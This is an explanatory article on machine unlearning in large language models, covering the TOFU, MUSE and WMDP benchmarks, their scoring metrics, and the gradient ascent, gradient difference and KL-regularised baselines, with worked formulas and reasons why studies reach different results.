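# Gradient ascent, gradient difference and KL-regularised baselines in language-model unlearning, and why studies disagree about them

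## What unlearning is and how it is scored

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A large language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. The data to remove might be one person's records, a series of novels, or technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Researchers who propose an unlearning method usually compare it with three simple baselines. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the unwanted data. Gradient difference combines this with ordinary training on data worth keeping. The third baseline instead combines gradient ascent with a penalty, based on KL divergence, for drifting away from the model's earlier predictions. Some studies report that these baselines wreck the model, while others report that they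 compete with newer methods when properly tuned.

### Why remove data from a finished model

Large language models memorise some of their training text, including personal data, and can reproduce it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their data erased. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites the €15 million privacy fine that Italy's data protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024. A court later set the fine aside.

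Copyright is another reason for unlearning. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models count as reproductions under German law, partly because a simple prompt could retrieve them. But The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* noted that the ruling was not yet final, and that a UK court had held that AI models are not infringing copies.

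The remaining motive is safety. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find prompts that get around the refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model without the hazardous knowledge is safer even when this happens, because it has no useful information to reveal.

The obvious remedy is to delete the data and retrain the model, which works by construction but which almost nobody can afford. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes even partial retraining as prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters. Some early methods split the data into shards and trained a separate sub-model on each, so that a deletion meant retraining only one of them, but a developer has to plan for this before training starts. Deletion requests also keep coming. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example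 of Alice, who asks for erasure, and Bob, who asks 31 days later. Because the GDPR sets a 30-day deadline, the developer cannot wait and handle both requests together.

Developers have made the same point to regulators. *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), records that developers responding to a consultation mainly argued that retraining to erase personal data would be impractical or not technically feasible, and proposed output filters instead. In October 2026 the ICO acknowledged that current training practices present "technical challenges" for complying with data protection law, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*. A filter blocks an answer without changing the model's parameters, whereas unlearning, in the sense that matters for the three baselines, changes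 them.

### The two data sets and the two reference models

The *forget set* contains the training examples whose influence unlearning should remove, and the *retain set* contains examples on which the model should keep its performance. In the textbook case, the retain set is the rest of the training data, but researchers often use a sample of it or a substitute. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) call the corresponding goals removal and retention in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*.

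The *original model* is the model before unlearning. The *retrained model* is trained the same way but without the forget set, and it serves as the ideal result. Some papers call the retrained model the "retain model", and some call the original model the "target model".

Training involves randomness, such as the order of the examples, so two retrained models will not have identical parameters. Xu and colleagues therefore define exact unlearning as a procedure that produces the same distribution of parameters as retraining would, over all the random choices. Matching the retrained model's answers on a finite list of prompts does not meet this standard. The three baselines are approximate methods, which are designed to meet a weaker standard.

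When retraining a full model would take too much compute, researchers use a smaller problem to get a retrained model for comparison. They take a public model that has never seen the data in question and fine-tune two copies of it (train them briefly on a small extra data set), one on the forget and retain sets together and the other on the retain set alone. The first copy serves as the original model and the second as the retrained one. This takes little compute, but it limits the study to knowledge that the model picked up late and from a small, known source.

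### Next-token loss and KL divergence

At each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\ell = -\log p(\text{correct token})$$

If the text so far is "The capital of France is", a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, using natural logarithms. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The loss reaches zero only when the probability is 1, and it has no upper limit, because the probability can always get closer to zero.

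The loss for a longer answer is the average of the losses on its tokens. If the tokens of a three-token answer get probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their losses are 0.105, 0.693 and 0.223, and the average is 0.34. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to lower this average, while gradient ascent adjusts them to raise it.

The loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two whole distributions. For an original distribution $P$ and a current distribution $Q$ over the same tokens,

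$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Suppose the original model gives the three tokens in a vocabulary probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the model in training now gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.236 − 0.081 − 0.069, or about 0.085. If it instead gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the divergence rises to 1.17. Identical distributions give exactly zero. The order matters somewhat, since swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the first case gives 0.092 instead of 0.085. The usual KL baseline puts the original model first, so it penalises the current model most for giving low probabilities to tokens that were likely under the original model.

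### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Much of the evidence about the baselines comes from one benchmark, *TOFU* (the Task of Fictitious Unlearning). To build it, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. Since the authors do not exist, a model can only have learned about them from this data set, and the experimenters control how often it saw each fact.

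In a trial run with a generic prompt, GPT-4 gave most of its fictional authors a birth year between 1970 and 1980, very often 1975, and filled their book titles with words like "echoes", "whispers" and "tides". The researchers therefore fixed each author's birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' occupations in advance and took title words from a catalogue of real books.

TOFU has three forget sets, which cover 1%, 5% and 10% of the data, or 2, 10 and 20 authors with 40, 200 and 400 questions respectively. The other authors form the retain set. Two further sets of questions, on real authors and on general world facts, measure how far any damage spreads beyond the invented authors. The original experiments used Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, and Microsoft's smaller Phi-1.5, but many later ones use newer models. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025),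 a shared code library for unlearning experiments, supplies new starting models from the Llama 3 family and tests them on paraphrased questions, so two "TOFU results" may come from different tests.

MUSE uses real text. Its News part randomly splits BBC articles published after August 2023 into a forget set, a retain set and a holdout set that no model trains on. Its Books part uses the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and pages from a fan wiki as the retain set.

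WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests for hazardous knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The version that Li and colleagues released in March 2024 had 4,157 questions, while Dorna and colleagues count 3,668. The aim of unlearning is to lower a model's accuracy on these questions but not on general tests. WMDP starts from models as their developers released them and has no list of the documents that taught them the material, so it offers no model retrained without those documents for comparison.

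### Scoring a single answer

One question in TOFU is "What genre of books does Carmen Montenegro predominantly write in?" The answer in the training data is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." Several scores start from a question-answer pair like this one.

*Answer probability* measures how likely the model is to produce the exact reference answer. Multiplying the token probabilities would tend to give long answers lower scores, so Maini and colleagues raise the product to the power of one over the number of tokens. The three-token answer from earlier has a product of 0.36, and its cube root is 0.71. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) equivalently defines the score as the exponential of minus the average loss, which for this answer is $e^{-0.34}$, or 0.71. Any method that raises the loss on an answer therefore lowers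 this score. For real authors and world facts, TOFU instead uses the correct option's share of the probability given to several options.

*ROUGE* compares the model's written answer with a reference answer. The model generates its answer by greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at every step. TOFU uses ROUGE-L recall, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both answers and divides its length by the length of the reference. If the model writes that Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Romance, it matches eight of the ten reference words and scores 0.8, although it has the one relevant fact wrong. A model that never learned the facts also scores above zero. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on TOFU's questions before it had seen any of the invented authors, and 0.98 after fine-tuning.

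*Extraction strength* is much stricter. It depends on how much of the answer the model must be given before it completes the rest exactly. If the answer has $T$ tokens and the shortest sufficient prefix has $k$, the score is $1 - k/T$. As *Learning What to Forget* (2026) explains, a score of 1 means that the model reproduces the whole answer word for word from the question alone, and 0 means that no prefix of the answer lets it complete the rest.

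If each word of the Montenegro answer counts as one token, the model that writes "Romance" goes wrong from every prefix up to "the genre of". Given "the genre of Historical", it presumably adds "Fiction", so it needs nine of the ten words and scores 0.1, against 0.8 on ROUGE. This strictness can also understate what a model knows, because a model that knows the genre but has drifted to a different phrasing can score near zero.

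### The Truth Ratio

A model can stop producing the right answer and still find it more plausible than a wrong one. The Truth Ratio is meant to catch this. GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of each correct answer, here "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", along with five false variants in the same mould, one of which ends in "Romance". The paraphrase takes the place of the original wording because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence the model trained on. The ratio is

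$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of the five wrong answers}}{\text{probability of the paraphrased right answer}}$$

with every probability adjusted for length as above. Suppose the original model gives the paraphrase 0.60 and the wrong answers 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03. The wrong ones average 0.06, so $R$ is 0.10. In this formula a *low* value means that the model still favours the truth.

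Unfortunately the name covers several formulas. Dorna and colleagues turn the score round, dividing the right answer's probability by the sum of right and wrong, so that a high value means the model has the knowledge. They also describe TOFU's own version as the smaller of the ratio and its inverse, which differs from the formula printed in the TOFU paper, even though three people worked on both. Invented numbers for the Montenegro question show how the versions part:

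| Model | Right answer | Wrong answers (average) | Wrong ÷ right | Smaller of ratio and inverse | Right ÷ (right + wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the fact | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Never saw the fact | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Pushed to prefer wrong answers | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

A reader who meets a "Truth Ratio of 0.9" in a paper cannot tell what it means without checking the formula.

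### Model utility

TOFU condenses performance outside the forget set into one number, model utility. It takes answer probability, ROUGE and the Truth Ratio on each of three sets (the retain set, real authors and world facts), which makes nine numbers. For this purpose the Truth Ratio becomes $1 - R$, or zero if that is negative, so that higher is better throughout. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine:

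$$\text{model utility} = \frac{9}{\frac{1}{x_1} + \frac{1}{x_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{x_9}}$$

Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that good scores could not hide a very bad one, and a single low score reduces it sharply. If all nine scores are 0.8, model utility is 0.8. If one of them falls to 0.1, utility drops to 0.45. If that score falls to 0.01, utility is 9/(10 + 100), or about 0.08, while an ordinary average would still be 0.71. A reported utility close to zero can therefore result from a general collapse or from the failure of a single component, and readers need the nine separate scores to tell which.

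### Forget quality

Unlike the scores described so far, forget quality requires a retrained model. The Truth Ratio is computed for both the unlearned and the retrained model on every question in the forget set, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two sets of values. For each set, the test plots the fraction of values below any given point, then finds the largest vertical gap $D$ between the two curves. From this gap it calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. TOFU uses this p-value as forget quality. A high value means that the test detects no significant difference between the unlearned and retrained models, with 0.05 as the usual threshold.

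Maini and colleagues compared retrained models with one another, each fine-tuned on a different share of the data, and found p-values on forget data from 0.77 to 0.99. On the 10% forget set, comparing a model fine-tuned on all the data with a retrained model gave a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-19}$.

The number of questions has a large effect. With $n$ questions per model, the formula in the TOFU paper reduces to

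$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

The p-value is capped at 1. On the 1% forget set, where $n$ is 40, a gap $D$ of 0.3 gives a p-value of about 0.055, which just passes. The same gap on the 10% set, where $n$ is 400, gives about $5 \times 10^{-16}$. Forget quality therefore can't be compared directly across forget sets of different sizes, and a difference of many powers of ten between two methods can reflect a fairly modest difference in $D$. A model that outputs gibberish can also score well by assigning equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers, so the benchmark always pairs forget quality with model utility.

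### Membership inference

A membership inference test uses a model's outputs to infer whether an example was in its training data. Models usually have a lower loss on text they trained on, so an unusually low loss suggests that the example was included. Suppose someone asks a hospital to remove their record from a diagnostic model. Even if the model no longer reproduces the record, an outsider who could tell that it was once in the training data would learn something about the patient's health.

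Lee and colleagues run the test on MUSE by comparing the forget set with the holdout set. Their detector, Min-K% Prob, scores a passage by the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. They report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that a random passage from the forget set scores as less familiar than a random holdout passage. A value of 0.5 means that the two sets are indistinguishable. On News, the original model's AUC was close to 0 because the forget articles nearly always scored as more familiar. The retrained model's AUC was 0.47.

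Their score, PrivLeak, measures the distance from the retrained model:

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

The original News model scores about −100%. A clearly negative score after unlearning indicates under-unlearning, meaning the model's loss on the forget set is still too low. A clearly positive score indicates over-unlearning, where the method has pushed that loss above what a model that never saw the forget set would show, which can also reveal that the set was trained on. An AUC of 0.94 on News would score +100%, as far from the ideal as the original model. In MUSE, scores between −5% and +5% are acceptable.

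Researchers usually treat lower answer probability, ROUGE and extraction strength on the forget set as better, all the way down to zero. A method that overshoots the retrained model can therefore get the best scores on these metrics and still fail on PrivLeak.

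## The three baseline objectives

All three baselines change a model's parameters in small steps, as ordinary fine-tuning does. They differ in the objective, the quantity that training pushes down. Each objective builds on the average next-token loss, which in symbols is

$$\ell(q, a; \theta) = -\frac{1}{|a|} \sum_{i=1}^{|a|} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

Here $q$ is a question, $a$ is its reference answer, $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. The term $p_\theta(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to the $i$-th answer token given the question and the earlier answer tokens. The losses $L(F;\theta)$ and $L(R;\theta)$ are the averages of $\ell$ over the forget set $F$ and the retain set $R$. Maini and colleagues use this form in TOFU, where the question serves as context and only the answer's tokens count towards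 the loss.

### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent puts a minus sign in front of the loss on the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = -L(F;\theta)$$

Training software minimises whatever objective it receives, and making $-L$ smaller makes $L$ larger. In the simplest case, one step with learning rate $\eta$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \nabla L(F;\theta)$$

where the gradient $\nabla L(F;\theta)$ lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases.

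In a gradient ascent step on TOFU's question about Carmen Montenegro, the program computes the model's loss on the reference answer and works backwards through the network to find the gradient. The optimiser (the rule that converts gradients into parameter changes) then moves the parameters in the direction that raises the loss. "Historical" and "Fiction" become less likely, but so do "writes", "in" and "the", because the objective covers every token of the answer. The objective also doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

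Gradient ascent for unlearning came from earlier work on classifiers. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) applied it to language models by negating the training objective, with no retain term. They used GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters and 200-token passages known to be fairly easy to extract. They counted a passage as forgotten once two memorisation scores had fallen to the average for text outside the training data, and they reported little or no loss of general ability in the larger models.

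Gradient ascent is usually justified as a way to undo training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) write in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the original model minimised its loss on both the forget and retain sets, so maximising the loss on the forget set should roughly revert that set's share of the optimisation. This is plausible for one small step taken right after the training step it reverses. The justification is much weaker over many steps, because the objective contains no information about the model's state before it learned the data and no term that would stop ascent there.

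An ascent step also changes the loss on text outside the forget set. *Confess What You Know* (2026) gives a first-order estimate of the change for any other data set $D$:

$$\Delta L(D) \approx \eta \, \nabla L(F;\theta) \cdot \nabla L(D;\theta)$$

The dot means multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding up the products. For example, if a model has two parameters, a forget gradient of (3, 1) and a learning rate of 0.01, a text with the gradient (2, −1) gives a dot product of 5, so its loss rises by about 0.05. A text with the gradient (−1, 3) gives a dot product of zero, so its loss barely changes. Questions about TOFU's other invented authors share their format and much of their wording with the forget set, so their gradients probably have larger dot products with the forget gradient than those of unrelated text.

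### Gradient difference

Gradient difference adds the ordinary loss on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}}(\theta) = -L(F;\theta) + \lambda \, L(R;\theta)$$

The retain weight $\lambda$ scales the second term relative to the first. Maini and colleagues omit it, which is equivalent to setting $\lambda = 1$.

In each step, the program draws a retain example for every forget example, computes both losses, combines them as in the formula and takes a single gradient of the result. If the ascent term alone would change a parameter by −2 and the retain term alone by +3, in units of the learning rate, the parameter moves by +1. Each step processes twice as many texts as plain ascent, so it takes about twice as much compute.

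Maini and colleagues credit gradient difference to Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*. That paper is about agents that learn one task after another. In one example, a service robot has helped its owner through a medical treatment, and the owner later wants no trace of this to show when a friend visits. Liu and colleagues' own method achieves exact unlearning without ascent by saving extra models, which requires more storage. They also warn that over-unlearning can leak private information, a risk that also applies to the ascent half of gradient difference.

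### Gradient ascent with a KL penalty

The third baseline replaces the retain loss with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA+KL}}(\theta) = -L(F;\theta) + \lambda \, \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{s \in R} \frac{1}{|s|} \sum_{i=2}^{|s|} \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{orig}}(\cdot \mid s_{<i}) \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid s_{<i})\big)$$

Here $s$ is a retain text of $|s|$ tokens, containing both the question and the answer, and $s_{<i}$ is the part before position $i$. $P_{\text{orig}}$ and $P_\theta$ are the original and current models' next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary. TOFU again uses $\lambda = 1$.

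The KL-regularised baseline treats the forget texts the same way as plain gradient ascent. It also runs each retain text through the current model and a frozen copy of the original, and compares their predicted distributions at every position. The average divergence is added to the negated forget loss, and only the current model is updated. This requires either keeping the frozen copy in memory or storing the original model's predictions in advance. The penalty doesn't require correct answers because its target is the original model's predictions, including any mistakes.

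Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, proposed an early version with three terms and a weight on each:

$$\epsilon_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{fgt}} + \epsilon_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rdn}} + \epsilon_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{nor}}$$

The first term is the negated loss on unwanted outputs. The second trains the model to answer unwanted prompts with randomly chosen, unrelated responses. The third is the KL divergence from the original model on "normal" data, which can be any harmless prompts and responses and need not come from the training set.

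They wanted to stop harmful, copyrighted or false outputs when only examples of bad output were available, and they accepted meaningless strings in their place. Unlike TOFU, they did not use a retrained model as their standard. They argued that large models have enough capacity to tolerate gradient ascent, but in their own trial, a 1.3-billion-parameter model also answered ordinary questions with nonsense after about 1,000 batches of plain ascent on harmful examples. This showed that some protection was needed. Maini and colleagues kept the ascent and KL terms, left out the random responses and the weights, and called the result KL Minimization.

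### How hard each term pushes

The formulas have one term for forgetting and one for retention, but the two are not necessarily balanced, because the strength of each depends on how confident the model is at that point in training.

Before a model outputs probabilities, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_j$ into probabilities:

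$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

For the loss on a single token, $-\log p_c$, where $c$ is the correct token, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_c)}{\partial z_c} = -(1 - p_c), \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_c)}{\partial z_j} = p_j \quad \text{for every other token } j$$

Gradient ascent lowers the correct token's logit with a strength of $1 - p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the model gives that token, and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's probability. The downward push is 0.1 when $p_c$ is 0.9 and 0.99 when $p_c$ is 0.01.

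Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Historical", "Romance" and "Crime", and that "Historical" is correct. The table shows one ascent step of size 1, applied directly to the logits, from three starting points.

| Probabilities before | Push on "Historical" | Probabilities after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | −0.10 | 0.885, 0.082, 0.034 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
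| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | −0.50 | 0.318, 0.425, 0.256 | 0.69 | 1.14 |
| 0.01, 0.69, 0.30 | −0.99 | 0.002, 0.771, 0.227 | 4.61 | 6.17 |

The same step raises the loss by less than 0.02 when the model gives the answer a high probability and by nearly 1.6 when that probability is very low. Ordinary training has the same factor but moves in the other direction, so it slows down as the probability approaches 1. Under ascent, the push grows as the probability falls and stays close to 1 however small the probability becomes. In the last row, probability also concentrates on "Romance", which was already ahead, while "Crime" loses some even though its logit rose. Zhang and colleagues base their explanation of collapse on this persistent push, and their bounded replacement, NPO, weakens it once an answer has become unlikely.

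The retain loss pulls the other way with the same factor, so it is weak until unlearning damages the model's predictions on retain data. If a retain token has a probability of 0.98, the upward pull on its logit is only $0.02\lambda$. If unlearning lowers that probability to 0.5, the pull rises to $0.5\lambda$.

A toy calculation illustrates why the retain weight $\lambda$ could matter a great deal. Suppose that half of every update to a forget token's logit also applies to some retain token's logit. Once the forget token's probability is close to zero, this lowers the retain token's logit by about 0.5 per step. The retain loss offsets the decrease when $\lambda(1-p) = 0.5$, where $p$ is the retain token's probability. The retain token therefore settles at a probability of 0.5 with $\lambda = 1$ and 0.9 with $\lambda = 5$. Real models have many overlapping tokens and the overlap varies, so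 these figures are only illustrative.

For the KL penalty, the derivative with respect to each logit is the current probability minus the original one:

$$\frac{\partial \, \mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{orig}} \| P_\theta)}{\partial z_j} = P_\theta(j) - P_{\text{orig}}(j)$$

At the first step, the model being unlearned is identical to the reference model, so the gradient of the KL penalty is zero and GA+KL takes the same step as plain gradient ascent. The penalty affects updates only after the model's weights have changed.

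In the earlier example, the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the current model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The KL penalty raises the first logit by 0.2 and lowers the other two by 0.1 each. If the first token is the correct one, the retain loss raises its logit by 0.5. Once the original probabilities are restored, the KL penalty is zero, but the retain loss still raises that logit by 0.3 because its target is a probability of 1. Gradient difference can therefore keep training the model on retain examples past the original probabilities, while the KL penalty only pulls it back to them.

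On TOFU this difference may be small for the answers. A fine-tuned model reproduces them almost word for word, so before unlearning it presumably puts nearly all the probability on the correct token, and the two targets almost coincide. They differ more on text that the model had not memorised before unlearning.

### One name, several objectives

Papers use different names for the same baseline. Zhang and colleagues call gradient difference GA+RT, where RT stands for "retain". *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with synthetic stories and biographies, calls it GD, which elsewhere usually means gradient descent. Papers also use the same name for different objectives, which is a more serious problem.

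One difference is the order of the two models in the KL term. Maini and colleagues put the original model first, as in the formula above, whereas Zhang and colleagues write the baseline with the current model first. The two versions behave similarly while the models are close. They part when the current model has nearly abandoned a token that the original favoured. Suppose that the original model gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the current model gives it 0.001, with the rest on a single alternative. TOFU's version pulls the token's logit up with a strength of 0.899. For the reversed version, the derivative is

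$$\frac{\partial \, \mathrm{KL}(P_\theta \| P_{\text{orig}})}{\partial z_j} = P_\theta(j)\left[\log \frac{P_\theta(j)}{P_{\text{orig}}(j)} - \mathrm{KL}(P_\theta \| P_{\text{orig}})\right]$$

which gives a pull of about 0.009, a hundred times weaker. The factor $P_\theta(j)$ in front is responsible, since it shrinks along with the token's probability. On paper, then, the reversed penalty offers much less help in recovering from severe damage.

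The reversal may exist only in the notation. Zhang and colleagues present the baseline as TOFU's own method, and in an appendix they write a related divergence, measured on the forget set, with the original model as the first argument. Ramakrishna and colleagues describe their KL baseline only in words, as a term that keeps the model close to the original. Which direction they use, and on which data they compute it, is unclear from their description.

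Studies also differ in which loss terms they include. Later work calls Yao and colleagues' method LLMU. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) keeps that name but drops the random responses, on the grounds that they suit question-answer data better, which leaves weighted ascent plus KL. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, the KL variants "extend the gradient difference approach", which suggests that they add a KL term to the retain loss, whereas in TOFU the KL term replaces the retain loss. *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes variants that use KL from those that use f-divergences, a broader family of measures of the gap between two distributions. It also treats the retain loss and the divergence penalties as ways of limiting how far the parameters move. This is only loosely true, because both depend on the model's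 outputs on particular texts, and the parameters can change a lot without changing those outputs.

Studies also differ in whether they sum or average the loss over tokens. Jang and colleagues sum it over the whole passage and *Confess What You Know* sums it over the answer, whereas Maini and colleagues average it. With a sum, a 40-token answer has twice as many terms as a 20-token answer. All passages in Jang and colleagues' experiments had 200 tokens, so the sum was 200 times the average. The choice matters more when an objective has two terms. If a program sums the ascent loss over a 20-token answer but averages the retain loss, a stated retain weight of 1 is equivalent to a weight of 1/20 with both losses averaged.

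TOFU computes its ascent and retain losses only on the answers, but its KL term compares the models at almost every token position, including those in the questions. Part of the KL penalty therefore discourages changes in how the model predicts the wording of questions.

The formulas also average over the whole retain set, while TOFU's runs draw at most one retain example for each forget example, to keep computation proportional to the size of the forget set. The 10% forget set leaves 3,600 retain questions, nine times the number of forget questions. A study that used all of them on each pass over the forget set would apply the same formula to nine times as much retain data.

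Papers also differ in how they weight the ascent and retain terms. Dorna and colleagues write gradient difference with a weight $\gamma$ on the ascent term and $\alpha$ on the retain term, but tune only $\alpha$, from 1 to 10. Zhang and colleagues set both weights to 1 for the baselines. The cyber-defence survey uses separate strengths for forgetting and retention. To compare them, a reader has to divide the retain weight by the ascent weight, which gives the $\lambda$ used here.

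| Source | Terms besides gradient ascent | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | None | None |
| Yao and colleagues | Random responses and KL, original model first | One on each term |
| Maini and colleagues | Retain loss, or KL with the original model first | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Retain loss, or KL written with the current model first | All equal to 1 |
| *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* | KL | One on each term |
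| Dorna and colleagues | Retain loss; no GA+KL among the listed methods | $\gamma$ on ascent, $\alpha$ on retain |
| Ramakrishna and colleagues | Retain loss, or KL described in words | None in the formulas |

### Why the ratio of the weights matters most

With plain gradient descent, the weights would also affect the size of each step. Doubling both weights would double the gradient, which has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Maini, Zhang and Dorna and their colleagues all use AdamW instead, an optimiser that rescales the gradient. For each parameter, AdamW keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and moves the parameter by approximately

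$$-\eta \, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

AdamW updates each parameter in proportion to $m/\sqrt{v}$, where $m$ is a running average of the gradient and $v$ is a running average of its square. It also shrinks the parameter slightly towards zero, by an amount that does not depend on the gradient (weight decay). If both loss weights increase tenfold, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both become ten times as large, so the step stays the same. Zhang and colleagues likewise note that changing the weights of their loss terms does not change the effective learning rate, because AdamW is scale-invariant.

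Changing the ratio of the two weights changes the direction of the combined gradient. Suppose that for two parameters the ascent term has gradients of 4 and −2 and the retain loss has gradients of −1 and 3. With weights of 1 and 1, the combined gradient is (3, 1), and with weights of 10 and 10, it is (30, 10). AdamW's first step is the same in both cases. With weights of 1 and 5, the combined gradient is (−1, 13), so the first parameter moves the opposite way.

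A weight on plain gradient ascent therefore does almost nothing under AdamW, because there is no second term to balance it against. Only the learning rate and the number of steps control how far the model moves. For gradient difference, halving the ascent weight is equivalent to doubling the retain weight. There are small exceptions because AdamW adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which matters when gradients are very small. Many training programs also cap the size of the gradient before passing it to AdamW, and scaling up the objective can make that cap take effect more often.

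AdamW also changes the role of the factor $1 - p$. At the first step, $m/\sqrt{v}$ is either 1 or −1 for nearly every parameter, so each moves by the full current learning rate even if the model is confident and the raw gradient is tiny. The factor then mainly determines which tokens and loss terms dominate the step's direction. A gradient that grows quickly, as it can in gradient ascent, may still lengthen the steps for a while, because the running average of squared gradients adjusts more slowly than the running average of gradients.

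### TOFU's default settings

Maini and colleagues use the same configuration for all their unlearning methods: AdamW with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a batch size of 32 question-answer pairs and five epochs, or passes through the forget set. The learning rate rises linearly from near zero during the first epoch (warm-up). They report weight decay settings of 0.01 and 0. They also tried learning rates of $10^{-6}$ and $5 \times 10^{-7}$, but found that even $10^{-6}$ was too small to change the model appreciably.

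Because the forget sets are small, five epochs amount to very few updates:

| Forget set | Questions | Updates in five epochs | Retain examples drawn (at most) | Share of the retain set (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | about 6 | 200 | 5% |
| 5% | 200 | about 31 | 1,000 | 26% |
| 10% | 400 | about 62 | 2,000 | 56% |

Fine-tuning on all 4,000 questions with the same batch size and number of epochs takes about 625 updates, compared with six on the 1% forget set. Warm-up takes up roughly the first of those six, and gradient difference leaves at least 95% of the retain set unused. Training for five epochs means ten times as much ascent on the largest forget set as on the smallest.

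Later studies often keep the learning rate and batch size but change the number of epochs. Zhang and colleagues unlearn for ten epochs, with a learning rate that declines after the first. Ramakrishna and colleagues also use ten and describe their settings as similar to those of TOFU and MUSE, although TOFU's main experiments use five. Dorna and colleagues try learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for gradient difference. Jang and colleagues, in earlier work, used $5 \times 10^{-5}$ throughout, without warm-up, and put all the passages to be forgotten into a single batch because smaller batches did more harm to the model's general abilities.

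## The case that gradient ascent itself causes the collapse

On one explanation, the baselines fail because of what gradient ascent optimises, and better settings can only delay the failure. The loss on the forget set can rise without limit, so the objective has no minimum where training could settle. The gradient from a token also doesn't weaken as the token becomes less likely. Training therefore keeps changing the model's parameters after the model has forgotten the data, and because its other abilities depend on the same parameters, these changes eventually ruin them too.

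If gradient ascent itself causes the collapse, a gradient ascent run should look good only briefly, as the model passes the retrained model. A method whose updates shrink during training should also do much better under otherwise equal conditions.

### Runs that end in collapse

Zhang and colleagues gave the standard version of this explanation and called the failure "catastrophic collapse". They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU and ran each unlearning method for ten epochs with five random seeds. On the 1% forget set, they scored the model after every update. Forget quality under plain gradient ascent peaked at the sixth update and then fell steeply. On the 5% and 10% sets, it also rose and fell, but never reached the 0.05 threshold. Meanwhile, model utility dropped to zero and the model began producing gibberish.

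The brief peak fits the explanation well. Forget quality is high only while the model's Truth Ratios resemble those of the retrained model, so a model that trains past this point will score well for a few updates and then badly. TOFU's default of five epochs also gives about six updates on the 1% set. A study that keeps the default may therefore stop near the peak, while one that doubles the epochs will go past it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can prevent the collapse, but they found no pattern that a user could use to decide when to stop.

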